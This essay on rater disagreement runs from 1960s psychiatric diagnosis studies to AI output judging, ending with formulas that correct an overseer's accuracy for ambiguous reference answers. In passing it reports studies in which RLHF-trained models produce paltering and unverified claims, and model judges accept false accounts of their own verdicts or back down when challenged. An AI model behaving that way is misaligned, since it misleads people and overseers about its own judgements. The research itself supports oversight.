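Psychiatrists began studying why they disagree long before anyone graded AI outputs. Most mental disorders have no blood test that settles the diagnosis, so diagnosis depends on what patients report, what clinicians notice and how the diagnostic manual defines each disorder. Kreitman, Sainsbury and colleagues (1961), in *The Reliability of Psychiatric Assessment*, examined why psychiatrists in an English mental health service sometimes disagreed. The most frequently quoted figures come from two American studies published in 1962.

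### The 1962 studies

In *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses* (Beck, Ward and colleagues, 1962), pairs of psychiatrists independently examined 153 patients using the standard diagnostic categories of the time. They gave the same specific diagnosis in 54% of cases, and in 81% of the cases where both said they were certain. The patients in those cases may have had obvious symptoms or fitted the categories unusually well, so the higher figure doesn't explain why psychiatrists disagreed about the others.

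The psychiatrists could also name an alternative diagnosis. When Beck and colleagues counted any match between one psychiatrist's diagnoses and the other's, agreement rose to 82%. Many pairs apparently had the same diagnosis in mind but ranked it differently, much as judges with overlapping response sets can tick different options. *Syndromes of Psychosis*, a letter by Kreitman (1964), gives the study's conclusion that about two-thirds of the conflicting diagnoses differed in emphasis rather than substance. Some of the rise, though, comes from the greater chance of a match when each psychiatrist names two diagnoses. Psychiatrists picking at random from ten equally common diagnoses would match 10% of the time with one pick each and 38% with two.

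*The Psychiatric Nomenclature* (Ward, Beck and colleagues, 1962) then examined why such pairs disagreed. *The Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis Revisited* (Aboraya, Rankin and colleagues, 2006) explains that one psychiatrist interviewed the patient, a second did the same after a few minutes' rest, and the two then met to establish why their diagnoses differed. Ward and colleagues attributed 62.5% of the disagreements to inadequate diagnostic categories, 32.5% to inconsistency in the psychiatrists and 5% to inconsistency in the patients.

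The sample was 40 cases, according to Aboraya (2007), so the percentages represent 25, 13 and 2 cases. The 95% confidence interval for the share due to the categories is about 47% to 76%.

The coding is a bigger problem than the sample size. The psychiatrists who disagreed also decided why they had disagreed, and they could blame the manual without either of them admitting a mistake. The small share of disagreements attributed to patients partly reflects the design, because few patients change much in a few minutes.

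The three causes also don't correspond to interpretive disagreement and judging error. Diagnostic categories can be inadequate because their definitions are unclear, or because a patient fits two of them and the psychiatrist has to put one first. Psychiatrists can be inconsistent because they ask different questions as well as because they misjudge the answers. The study therefore doesn't show that 62.5% of disagreement is interpretive and 32.5% is error.

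### Five sources of variance

In the 1970s, Robert Spitzer, Jean Endicott and Eli Robins, who were developing explicit diagnostic criteria for research, distinguished five sources of disagreement. The examples here are invented:

| Source | Example | Design that removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject variance | The patient is drunk at the first interview and in withdrawal at the second | Both clinicians assess the same interview |
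| Occasion variance | The patient has the same illness but has partly recovered by the second interview | Both clinicians assess the same interview |
| Information variance | Only one clinician asks about past episodes of mania | Both clinicians watch one recording |
| Observation variance | Both hear the patient mention voices, but only one notices or remembers it | Both clinicians work from one written list of symptoms |
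| Criterion variance | Both note the same symptoms but require different ones for schizophrenia | Both clinicians apply the same explicit criteria |

An investigator can estimate how much a source contributes to disagreement by comparing agreement with and without it. Having both clinicians judge the same recording removes the first three sources together. To separate information variance from changes in the patient, the clinicians can instead interview the patient on separate occasions using the same script. Any gain in agreement over free interviews comes from asking the same questions. Having both clinicians judge the same written list of symptoms removes observation variance too, which leaves differences in criteria and mistakes in applying them. Adding explicit criteria to the list then shows how much of the remaining disagreement a common definition can remove.

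Spitzer, Endicott and Robins (1975) concluded that differences in criteria were the largest source of unreliable diagnoses. They recommended including explicit criteria in the third edition of the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM-III).

A later study coded the causes of individual disagreements more carefully than Ward and colleagues had. For *Sources of unreliability in depression ratings* (2009), two raters interviewed each of 30 people with depression on the same day and explained their scores. Independent assessors compared the explanations with transcripts and videotapes, then coded the main reason for each discrepancy:

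| Main reason | Share of discrepancies |
|---|---|
| Interpretation variance | 39% |
| Information variance | 30% |
| Criterion variance | 27% |
| Observation variance | 4% |

Interpretation variance was added to the original five and means that raters attached different significance to what they had observed. Despite its name, it can result from judging errors as well as interpretive disagreement. Two raters may hear that a patient sleeps badly three nights a week and score it differently because the scale is vague about how often is "often". Or one of them may have chosen a score that the scale rules out, which would be a judging error.

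Agreement was highest among experienced raters who had been through calibration, which trains a group to score in the same way. Their intraclass correlation was 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. Beginners reached 0.77, and experienced raters without calibration 0.55. Each figure comes from about ten patients, so the order of the last two groups is uncertain. The calibrated raters also had significantly less criterion variance than the others, as one would expect if the training gave them common rules.

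Patients can account for a much larger share of diagnostic disagreements than the 5% in the Ward study. *Psychometric Properties of the Diagnostic Interview for Sexual Dysfunctions in Women* compares diagnoses from two interviews with the same women. In 73% of the mismatches under DSM-5, the manual's fifth edition, the women had given different information, such as how long their symptoms had lasted. Diagnosticians' mistakes accounted for few of the mismatches. A set interview and explicit criteria reduce disagreement from other sources, so changes in patients' answers account for a larger share of what remains.

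### Fixing the criteria

The US–UK Diagnostic Project drew attention to how differently whole groups of psychiatrists could use the same diagnosis. Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) recount in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century* that American psychiatrists diagnosed schizophrenia far more often than British ones, who more often diagnosed mood disorders. Part of the project used videotaped interviews, so both groups saw the same patients answer the same questions. One would expect a consistent national difference on the same tapes if "schizophrenia" had a broader meaning in New York than in London.

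Explicit criteria were already in development. A group in St. Louis wrote criteria for 15 conditions, and Spitzer and colleagues expanded them into the Research Diagnostic Criteria, which covered 25. *Research diagnostic criteria* (1978) reports high reliability for diagnoses made with them. These criteria became the basis for DSM-III, published in 1980. Earlier editions had described disorders briefly and in general terms. Under the newer style of criteria, a major depressive episode requires two weeks of depressed mood or loss of pleasure, plus four symptoms from a list.

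Field trials before publication seemed to show a large improvement, but those for DSM-5, three decades later, did not sustain it. Boberg and colleagues collected the kappas, including those from a 1974 review of earlier studies by Spitzer and Joseph Fleiss:

| Diagnosis | 1974 review | DSM-III trials | DSM-5 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Disorders of mood | 0.41 | 0.83 | 0.56 for bipolar I disorder, 0.28 for major depression |
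| Anxiety | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.20 for generalized anxiety disorder |

Aboraya argues that DSM-III did much to solve the problem of unclear categories, citing a survey in which 28 clinicians gave reasons for unreliable diagnoses. Of those reasons, 64% concerned clinicians and 15% concerned the classification. But the respondents were volunteers, and the final list had 15 different reasons about clinicians and one about the classification, so each respondent could add several reasons to the first group but only one to the second.

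### Why the kappas are not directly comparable

*DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (Regier, Narrow and colleagues, 2013) reports trials in which two clinicians interviewed each patient on separate occasions. All five sources could therefore contribute to disagreement, although the common criteria should have reduced the last. In the DSM-III trials, both clinicians rated the same interview for a third of the patients. Many reliability interviews for DSM-IV were on videotape, so both clinicians saw the same answers.

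A small example shows how much this matters. Suppose half of all patients have a disorder, and two clinicians who watch the same recording disagree about 10% of them. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.80. Now suppose the same clinicians interview patients separately, and 15% of patients change their account enough to reverse the correct diagnosis. The clinicians disagree if the account changes or their judgements differ, but not if both happen:

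$$0.15 \times 0.90 + 0.85 \times 0.10 = 0.22$$

Kappa falls to 0.56, with no change in the clinicians' skill or in the criteria.

Kappa also depends on how common a disorder is. If only one patient in ten had the disorder and each clinician diagnosed it at that rate, 10% disagreement on the recordings would give a kappa of 0.44 instead of 0.80.

The trials also differed in their patients, interviews and categories. DSM-IV trials used selected patients, specialist clinics and structured interviews. The DSM-5 trials took ordinary clinic patients, including those with several disorders or unclear symptoms, and clinicians interviewed them in their usual way. The DSM-III figure of 0.83 covers all mood disorders, so two clinicians counted as agreeing even if one diagnosed major depression and the other bipolar disorder. The DSM-5 trials would have counted that as a disagreement about major depression.

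These differences probably don't explain the whole decline, since two-thirds of the DSM-III patients also had separate interviews and their clinicians also used ordinary interview methods. But the DSM-III estimates were imprecise because many diagnoses had fewer than six patients, and the trials gave no confidence intervals.

The labels for kappa values also changed. In the 1970s, Spitzer and Fleiss called only kappas above 0.7 satisfactory, while the DSM-5 trial investigators called 0.40 to 0.59 "good". Spitzer, Williams and Endicott, in *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, objected to the lower standard.

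Even within the DSM-5 trials, agreement varied widely between sites. For major depression, kappa ranged from 0.13 to 0.42. For borderline personality disorder, it was 0.75 in Toronto and 0.34 in Houston. The criteria were worded the same everywhere, so wording alone can't explain these gaps. The sites may have had different patients or clinicians, and the wording may be less clear for some patients than for others.

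### Reliability without validity

Critics argue that explicit criteria taught clinicians to agree on categories that may not correspond to distinct disorders. Kreitman had made the general point in 1964 using the example of phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the shape of the skull. Even if they had all agreed about where the bumps were, phrenology would still have been worthless.

In *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, Kendell and Jablensky (2003) accept that explicit criteria greatly improved reliability, at least in research that used structured interviews. But they propose that a category defined by its symptoms is valid only if a "zone of rarity", where few people fall, separates it from other disorders and from normality. Most attempts to find such zones had failed. Small changes in the definition of major depression also produced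 large changes in how many people appeared to have it, which suggests that the definition cuts through a continuous range. Kendell and Jablensky stress that these findings do not prove the disorders are continuous, because few researchers had done the right kind of study.

They also defend the categories, arguing that a diagnosis can be useful without being valid in their sense if it helps predict the course of an illness or the response to treatment. Regier and colleagues reply instead that reliability has to come first. If clinicians cannot agree on who has a disorder, researchers can't expect the patients who receive the diagnosis to share a cause or respond to the same treatment.

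Both replies are reasonable, but neither rebuts the criticism. Regier and colleagues themselves point out that clinicians can measure a fever reliably without identifying a group of patients who share a disease. Kreitman's suggestion that valid categories would guarantee reliable diagnosis is too strong, because a careless clinician can miss a symptom even when the disease is distinct.

### Which lessons apply to written outputs

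Judges of a written output all see the same text, so two sources of disagreement in psychiatric diagnosis, subject variance and occasion variance, don't apply. Information variance mostly doesn't apply either, unless only some judges open the source files behind a report or judges may search the web. The fairest comparison is with clinicians who rate the same recording or written case, because figures from separate interviews include disagreement that judges of a fixed text cannot have.

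If we leave out information variance, interpretation accounts for about 56% of the remaining discrepancies in the 2009 depression study, criteria for 39% and observation for 6%. These proportions are unlikely to hold for AI outputs. The raters had conducted the interviews themselves, but a judge can skim a long report and miss a wrong figure, so failures of observation could be much more common among judges.

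The objection about validity takes a different form for AI outputs. A page limit for "concise" reports has to serve the intended reader, even if it doesn't match any natural boundary. If the limit doesn't serve that reader, judges may agree more with one another without agreeing more with experts, as in *Agreement Without Alignment*.

Boberg and colleagues ran the psychiatric study that most resembles judging written outputs. They asked 1,038 doctors in 19 countries to diagnose written cases from a list of 30 disorders. Each doctor was randomly assigned two of nine cases, and every doctor given a case saw the same information, apart from translation and small local adaptations. Two doctors given the same case agreed only about 55% of the time, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.48. Neither rank nor years of experience made a significant difference.

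The disagreements were concentrated in a few cases. These are the most common diagnoses for four of them:

| Reference diagnosis | Most common diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Schizophrenia (case 1) | Obsessive–compulsive disorder 41%, schizophrenia 37% |
| Schizophrenia (case 2) | Personality disorder 45%, schizophrenia 43% |
| Bipolar disorder (case 5) | Bipolar disorder 94% |
| Obsessive–compulsive disorder (case 8) | Obsessive–compulsive disorder 92% |

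Boberg and colleagues conclude from this pattern that the doctors were applying different interpretive frameworks rather than making random errors. The pattern is evidence against random guessing, but errors can also be systematic. The doctors were using ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification, which ranks disorders and requires doctors to give precedence to the higher-ranked one. The researchers think many doctors focused on the obsessive symptoms and gave too little weight to the psychotic ones that should have decided the diagnosis. A doctor who recognised the psychotic symptoms but ignored the ranking made a judging error, even if many colleagues did the same.

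Other doctors may have understood the task differently. The survey asked for an ICD-10 diagnosis but didn't explicitly tell them to work through the criteria, so some may have answered from an overall impression, as they would in a clinic. The survey collected diagnoses but not reasons, so its results don't show which doctors did this and which misapplied the rule.

The study also illustrates that easy control items can mislead evaluators. If an evaluator had used case 8 to check whether doctors could recognise obsessive–compulsive disorder, 92% would have passed, yet 41% of the doctors who read case 1 diagnosed it in a patient whose reference diagnosis was schizophrenia.

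## How judging errors come to be counted as legitimate interpretations

The psychiatrists who explained their own disagreements in 1962 could blame the diagnostic manual instead of each other. Judges of AI outputs can likewise blame the instructions when they are vague, and may sincerely believe this explanation. Adjudicators who classify the disputes can then mistake errors for legitimate interpretations, either by accepting a plausible explanation or by treating the disagreement itself as proof that the instructions were unclear.

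### Reasons that judges find afterwards

Suppose judge A misses a wrong figure in a policy report, passes the report, and later defends the pass by saying that legislators only need the recommendation. The instructions may allow that reading, but the pass is still an error if A was checking figures while grading.

People sometimes justify decisions they never made. In *choice blindness* experiments, a researcher secretly swaps the option a participant chose for another, then asks why they chose it. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes the first such experiment, in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces and were sometimes handed the other photograph through a card trick. They did not object at the time to 87% of the swaps, and some justified their choice with features found only in the face they had rejected.

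In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 participants compare pairs of AI answers and explain their choices on a separate page. Four times per participant, that page swapped the answers and presented the rejected one as the participant's choice. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps. One had chosen an answer that linked the name "morning star" to the planet Venus. The swapped answer said that Lucifer was a planet, and the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

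Some of these people may have noticed and said nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between photographs and, eight times, showed them the one they had not chosen. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps at the time. The total rose to 92% when it included swaps they correctly identified after learning about the trick. In a second experiment with 23 people and black-and-white faces, the figures were 60% and 72%. Participants' pupils also widened more after swaps than after ordinary trials, even when they did not object. Ten people in the first experiment never objected, and eight of them said they had simply given reasons for the photograph in front of them.

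This is good evidence against the idea that people are usually blind to their own choices. It is less reassuring for an adjudicator, because a person who knowingly explains a choice they didn't make can sound as sincere as one who has been fooled. None of these experiments involved a judge defending a missed fault, so they don't show how often that happens, but they do show that a sensible reason for a verdict is weak evidence of what led to it.

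Model judges can also defend verdicts they did not give. Wu calmly told 15 models that they had preferred the answer they had in fact rejected. Nine almost never accepted this, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. When the models' first replies had given a choice without reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still detected nearly every false claim. These models are older than today's leading ones, but the result is another argument for collecting reasons with verdicts.

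### Adjudicators who accept a plausible story

An adjudicator usually sees only the judge's explanation, which may be coherent. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people to rate their agreement with moral statements. A hidden paper slip then reversed two of the statements, so the participants' ratings now expressed the opposite opinions. When the researchers asked them to explain these ratings, 69% accepted at least one reversal.

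Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the participants' original opinions. By their unanimous judgment, 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their own view at least once. The raters' estimates of what participants believed correlated at 0.71 with the reversed ratings and at 0.59 with the unaltered ratings. The arguments for the false positions were therefore at least as easy to follow as those for genuine positions.

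People tend to be stricter with other people's arguments than with their own. In a 2015 experiment by Trouche, Johansson, Hall and Mercier, participants solved reasoning problems and later evaluated arguments presented as other people's, one of which was actually their own. More than half of those who did not notice rejected it. Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that about half of the participants did notice, and that the researchers excluded them. Those people had tended to do well on the problems, so the rest may just have been inattentive. The result is still some reason to have someone other than the judge decide whether to accept the judge's excuse.

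### Inferring ambiguity from disagreement

Adjudicators may also reason that if competent judges disagree, the instructions must be ambiguous, and therefore both verdicts must be legitimate. This reasoning is circular, because it would classify every disagreement between competent judges as interpretive, including those caused by missed figures.

Lawyers face the same problem with statutes. In *Ambiguity in Law*, Garner accepts that disagreement alone doesn't establish ambiguity, since lawyers and judges can be mistaken. But Garner also describes cases in which a trial court, an appeal court and a supreme court each call the same sentence clear and each give it a different meaning. If careful readers with the same tools keep disagreeing, that is at least some evidence that the sentence has more than one serious reading.

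Part of the confusion comes from the word "ambiguous". A 2010 paper by Ward Farnsworth, Dustin Guzior and Anup Malani, whose abstract appears in Litigation and Trial's *univ of chicago professors and judges debate ambiguity about ambiguity* (2010), distinguishes two meanings. A reader may be unsure what a text means, or readers may disagree about what it means even though each is certain. In the second sense, disagreement about the text is ambiguity. But judges of AI outputs disagree about verdicts, and two judges who interpret the rubric the same way can still reach opposite verdicts because one of them skipped a page.

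### How preferences affect readings

An adjudicator may care which judge turns out to be right. In *Implicit Bias in Legal Interpretation*, Farnsworth, Guzior and Malani (2011) studied how such preferences affect the reading of a text by giving more than 1,500 law students short cases that depended on an unclear statute. The students said which side they wanted to win as a matter of policy and then, setting that preference aside, which side had the better reading.

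In one case, the question was whether someone who sold an illegal videotape had to know that a performer was under 18. The share of students who favoured the government's reading depended heavily on what they wanted and on how the researchers put the question:

| Question | Students who strongly wanted the government to win | Students who strongly wanted the defendant to win |
|---|---|---|
| Which reading better fits the ordinary meaning? | 85% | 11% |
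| Which reading would ordinary readers of English choose? | 37% | 40% |

Asking students what the drafters had intended did much less to separate their answers from their preferences than asking how ordinary readers would understand the text. Across all the cases, each step on the four-point preference scale was associated with a shift of 0.53 points in students' own readings, 0.48 points in their guesses about the drafters and 0.21 points in their guesses about ordinary readers. The first two figures may overstate the effect of preferences, because some students may have come to prefer the outcome that their reading supported. But that wouldn't easily explain why the wording of the question made such a difference.

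Katz, of Bar-Ilan University, later had more success with ordinary meaning. In a test of 300 laypeople and 339 legal practitioners, sympathy for one side swayed participants less when they had to follow a law's plain meaning than when they had to consider its purpose or policy. The wording of the question mattered in both studies, but the best wording differed, so an evaluator should try more than one.

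An adjudicator's preferences can lead to strictness as well as leniency. Farnsworth and colleagues (2010) report that students with strong views about a case were much less likely to call the statute ambiguous. An adjudicator who is sure a report should fail may therefore dismiss a legitimate reading under which it passes. One who hopes a new oversight technique will succeed may be too generous to the overseers who used it.

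### Several judges misled by the same output

When many judges give the same verdict for the same reason, the verdict can look like a legitimate interpretation of the instructions. Suppose a policy report confidently states that independent evaluations support its recommendation, but its appendix shows that they do not. Six of ten judges believe the claim and pass the report, each explaining that legislators need a clear conclusion. The other four check the appendix and fail the report.

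The six judges' errors were not independent, because the same confident sentence misled them all. If each judge independently missed 12% of faults, six or more out of ten would miss the same one in only about one report in 2,500. An adjudicator who assumes independence might therefore conclude that the six can't all be wrong and must have a different idea of the audience. Something similar happened in Dong and colleagues' study, where all 12 experts accepted the narrator's mistake about DNA replication.

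Training AI systems on ratings may make them better at producing such sentences. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that evaluators prefer. After the training, more than 80% of responses got the top rating, an increase of 48%. In a simulated marketplace, the trained model also produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading people with literally true statements). These results are averages over many responses, so they don't measure how often several judges are misled by the same response.

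To find out whether a group of judges has been misled, an evaluator can show the same report to new judges and point out the appendix page that reveals the problem. If nearly all the new judges fail the report, the first group probably overlooked the problem. If the new judges split as before, the first group may really interpret the instructions differently.

### What lenient adjudication does to the count

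Suppose that 60 of 100 disagreements come from errors and 40 are interpretive. Adjudicators excuse 30% of the errors as legitimate interpretations and wrongly reject 5% of the real interpretations:

| True cause | Classified as error | Classified as interpretive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Interpretation | 2 | 38 | 40 |
| Total | 44 | 56 | 100 |

The adjudicators report that most disagreements are interpretive, but most are errors. Of the 56 disputes they call interpretive, 18 (almost a third) are judging errors that they excused.

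If the evaluator knows both rates, the true share is easy to recover. Let $s$ be the true interpretive share, $r$ the reported one, $u$ the share of errors that adjudicators excuse and $v$ the share of real interpretations that they reject. Then

$$r = (1-v)s + u(1-s) \quad\text{and so}\quad s = \frac{r-u}{1-u-v}$$

With the figures above, $s$ is (0.56 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30 − 0.05) = 0.40.

An evaluator can measure $u$, the share of judging errors that adjudicators call interpretive, by mixing control items with planted faults into the ordinary judging round. Judges who miss a fault defend their verdicts in the usual way, and these disputes go to the adjudicators along with disputes over ordinary items. If the adjudicators call 60 out of 200 control disputes interpretive, $u$ is 30%. The defenses have to come from judges who really missed the fault, because an evaluator who invents them may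 make them too weak.

Measuring $v$ requires disputes known to be interpretive. The evaluator can create these by assigning judges different audiences and keeping only the cases where each verdict is correct for that judge's audience. The adjudicators must not know about the assignment.

A small number of planted errors gives an imprecise estimate of $u$. If adjudicators excuse 15 out of 50, the 95% confidence interval for $u$ runs from about 19% to 44%, and the true interpretive share could be anywhere from 24% to 49%. If they excuse 60 out of 200, the share could be anywhere from 33% to 45%. Both ranges for the share treat $r$ and $v$ as exact. The planted errors also need to be as easy to excuse as the real ones. Adjudicators will excuse few judges who miss a false total but may excuse many who miss an omission, so planting only false totals could make $u$ too low and $s$ too high.

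### Safeguards and what they cost

The evaluator can make it harder for judges to invent an interpretation by listing the allowed ones before anyone judges. *Constructed Criteria* reports three studies in which people assigned applicants to stereotypically male or female jobs. They changed their idea of what the job required to suit the credentials of an applicant of the preferred gender, but this bias disappeared when they committed to criteria before learning the applicant's gender. The effect may not be as large for judging AI outputs, which is a different task from hiring. Wu also recommends explicit criteria before commitment. A list of allowed interpretations takes time to write, and whoever writes it has to guess which phrases judges will interpret differently.

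Another safeguard is to require judges to apply a reading consistently. If judge A says that wrong figures don't matter to legislators, A should pass other reports with wrong figures too. If A failed five of six such reports, A probably came up with the reading after the verdict. The evaluator needs enough similar reports for this check, which may mean planting faults and paying for extra judging. The check also can't catch a judge who has the same misconception every time, and it can be unfair to someone whose cut-off for a vague word shifts slightly from day to day.

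Adjudicators are less influenced by their own preferences if they decide which readings of the instructions to allow without seeing the verdicts. Someone first rewrites A's defence as a neutral question, such as "May a judge disregard a wrong figure if the recommendation is sound?" The adjudicators answer it from the instructions alone, and another person checks whether A's verdict follows from a reading they allowed. This requires more people, and the rewriting can lose details. Some questions also make little sense without a case, so the adjudicators may need an invented example.

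The task's author can often settle a question in minutes. Asking is better than guessing what the author intended, since the law students' guesses about drafters' intentions followed the students' own preferences. But an author who never considered the point can invent an intention as easily as a judge can invent a reading, so authors should answer before they see the verdicts. They should also say whether a careful reader could have understood the instructions differently, although people who write unclear instructions may be reluctant to admit that a careful reader could.

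### When the rules are too strict

Safeguards can also make legitimate interpretations look like errors. Suppose the evaluator's list allows only legislators and ministry specialists as the policy audience. If a judge read a report with local councillors in mind and failed it for omitting the costs to towns, the evaluator would count that as an error, even though the instructions don't exclude councillors.

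If a strict list reduces the share of excused errors to 5% but causes adjudicators to reject 40% of real interpretations, they will classify only 3 + 24 = 27 of the 100 disagreements as interpretive, when the true number is 40. This is an undercount of 13, whereas the lenient adjudicators overcounted by 16. The same formula corrects both counts, but only if the disputes used to measure $v$ include readings that are not on the list, which people who have not seen it can supply.

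Pressing judges to admit mistakes can have a similar effect. When Wu challenged 13 models about choices they had actually made, the median model backed down in 91.4% of cases. An evaluator who treats backing down as admitting a mistake will count many sound verdicts as errors.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that forcing borderline cases into a definite label hides the uncertainty. They point to qualitative researchers, who put material that fits none of their categories under a temporary "miscellaneous" heading and use it to revise the categories. An evaluator can likewise add "another reading" to the list and require judges to describe theirs before they see the output. Adjudicators who don't know the verdicts then decide whether the instructions allow that reading. If so, the evaluator adds it to the list and rechecks earlier disputes, so that every judge who had the same reading is treated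 the same way.

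## Correcting an overseer's measured accuracy for ambiguous reference answers

An accuracy score counts every mismatch with the expert's reference answers as the overseer's error, even when the expert made the mistake or the two read the instructions differently. An evaluator who can estimate how often each of these happens can correct the score, but first has to decide which accuracy to report.

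*Accuracy under the overseer's own reading* is the share of verdicts that are right given how the overseer understood the instructions. It shows how well the overseer checks work, and so whether training, more time or better tools would help. *Accuracy under the intended reading* is the share of verdicts that are right given what the task's author meant. It shows how far the author can rely on the verdicts if the instructions don't change.

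In the opening example, judge A was 100% accurate under A's own reading, but only 70% accurate if the author meant ministry specialists.

### The correction for pass-or-fail verdicts

Let $q$ be the overseer's accuracy under the overseer's own reading, $r$ the share of reference answers that are wrong under the intended reading, and $a$ the share of items on which the two readings dictate opposite verdicts. Where the readings dictate the same verdict, the overseer matches the reference if both are right or both are wrong:

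$$s = q(1-r) + (1-q)r = q(1-2r) + r$$

Where the readings dictate opposite verdicts, the two match only if exactly one of them errs, which has probability $1-s$. The measured agreement is therefore

$$M = (1-a)s + a(1-s) = s(1-2a) + a$$

and working backwards gives

$$s = \frac{M-a}{1-2a}, \qquad q = \frac{s-r}{1-2r}$$

Say an overseer matches 74% of the reference answers, and 5% of those answers are wrong. If the readings conflict on 15% of items, $s$ is 0.59 / 0.70 = 0.843 and $q$ is 0.793 / 0.90, or about 88%. If they conflict on only 5%, $q$ is about 80%. Other values of $a$ and $r$ give these results for the same 74%:

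| Share of items with conflicting readings | No wrong references | 5% wrong | 10% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 80% | 83% |
| 10% | 80% | 83% | 88% |
| 15% | 84% | 88% | 93% |
| 20% | 90% | 94% | 100% |

With $a$ at 25% and $r$ at 5%, the formula gives 103%. An impossible result like this means an estimate is wrong or an assumption has failed.

Accuracy under the intended reading is easier to find because it does not depend on $a$. It is $(M-r)/(1-2r)$, or about 77% for this overseer. An evaluator who only needs to know whether to trust the verdicts as they stand does not need to estimate $a$.

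### Uncertainty and wrong assumptions

The correction magnifies sampling error. With $a$ at 15% and $r$ at 5%, each percentage point of error in $M$ becomes about 1.6 points of error in $q$. If the 74% comes from 100 items, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 65% to 82%, and the interval for $q$ runs from 73% to 100%. With 400 items, the interval for $q$ still runs from 81% to 95%.

Those intervals treat $a$ and $r$ as exact. If $a$ could be anywhere from 10% to 20% and $r$ from 2% to 8%, $q$ could be anywhere from 81% to 98% even if $M$ were known perfectly. It is therefore more honest to report a range than a single corrected figure.

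If an evaluator estimates $a$ by applying the formula for control items to the same overseer and experts, the correction just returns the overseer's accuracy on the controls. It adds information only if $a$ comes from another source, such as recorded readings, randomly assigned readings or adjudicated disputes. The rate at which two experts disagree is a poor estimate of $r$, because the experts may also have read the instructions differently, and the correction would then count some of the ambiguity twice.

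The formula assumes that the overseer and the expert err independently. If the overseer also errs on all of the 5% of items with wrong references, $q$ is $s - r$, or 79% instead of 88%. Shared errors like these are common among models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language-model judges with Jev, a model that returns only probabilities for a fixed set of answers. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, the language models gave the same answer as Jev 96.0% of the time, compared with the 50.3% expected if their errors were independent.

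In that study, an answer is wrong if it differs from the human label, so some of the shared errors could come from a shared reading of the instructions. On six of the seven datasets with graded scales, Jev and all the language models scored the outputs lower on average than people did, which could happen if the human raters followed unwritten conventions. Either way, if one model supplied the reference answers and another is the overseer, it is a bad idea to assume that their errors are independent.

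The formula also assumes that the overseer is equally accurate on clear and ambiguous items. An overseer might instead be right on 90% of the items where the readings agree but only 75% of those where they conflict. With $a$ at 15%, the overseer's average accuracy is 88%, but the formula gives 93%, because some of the overseer's mistakes on the ambiguous items happen to match the reference. If the overseer misses faults more often than raising false alarms, the evaluator needs separate error rates for sound and faulty items, as with controls.

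### Scoring agreed and contested items separately

An evaluator who cannot estimate $a$ can still report two scores, one for items the experts agreed on and one for items they disagreed on. Rao and Callison-Burch do this for their judges. Reporting both scores requires no model of how errors arise, and a low score on the agreed items is hard to attribute to ambiguous instructions.

A high score on unanimous items is less informative because these items, like controls chosen by expert agreement, are probably easier than the rest. Experts may also agree because they share a reading of the instructions, so an overseer with a different but permissible reading will lose points even on these items.

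### Accepting any defensible verdict

A more generous method counts an overseer's verdict as correct if any reasonable reading supports it. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2024) proposes this for tasks where some items have more than one correct answer. In one example, raters decide whether "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American may take it as a friendly name for a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team, while a Dutch rater may know it as a wartime slur, so both "yes" and "no" are correct. In a simulation with invented data, scoring against a single answer underestimated performance under this definition, and the underestimate grew with the share of items that had more than one correct answer.

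The method is fair to an overseer who understood the instructions differently, but it overstates the accuracy of a careless one. If an overseer who assumes the readers are ministry specialists overlooks a report's thin evidence and passes it, the verdict still counts as correct, because someone who assumed the readers were legislators could defend it.

If both verdicts are defensible on a share $b$ of the items, nobody can lose a point on those, and the score is $(1-b)q + b$:

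| Overseer | Accuracy under own reading | Score if $b$ is 15% | Score if $b$ is 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 92% | 94% |
| Careless | 70% | 75% | 82% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 58% | 70% |

The careless overseer gains more than the careful one, so the gap between them shrinks from 20 points to 12 as $b$ rises to 40%. Lenient adjudicators make this worse, since each error they excuse as a legitimate interpretation adds to $b$. Publishing the coin-flipper's score alongside the overseer's shows the inflation. An evaluator who knows which items have only one defensible verdict can also score the overseer on those items alone, which gives $q$ directly if those items are as hard as the rest.

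### Bounds when the ambiguous items are only partly known

Finding every defensible verdict for every item takes a lot of work, so Guerdan and colleagues suggest calculating the lowest and highest scores consistent with what the evaluator knows. Their *prevalence bound* requires only the share of items with more than one correct answer, which an evaluator can estimate from a random sample. Their *partition bound* requires a list of the items that might have more than one correct answer.

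Suppose the overseer matches the reference answers on 74 of 100 pass-or-fail items. Every reference answer is at least defensible, but on 15 items the opposite verdict is defensible too, and nobody knows which 15. Accepting either verdict on those items gives a corrected score between 74% and 89%. The score stays at 74% if the overseer already matched the reference on all 15, and rises to 89% if all 15 are among the mismatches.

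Now suppose the evaluator has a list of 15 suspect items. The overseer matched the reference on 66 of the other 85 items and on 8 of the suspect ones. The score stays at 74% if none of the suspect items has a second defensible verdict, and rises to 81% if all of them do. Knowing which items might be ambiguous has cut the range from 15 points to 7.

These ranges apply to defensible verdicts, so they overstate the overseer's accuracy in the same way. Its accuracy under its own reading could be as low as 66%, because all 15 verdicts on the suspect items might be mistakes that happened to produce defensible verdicts.

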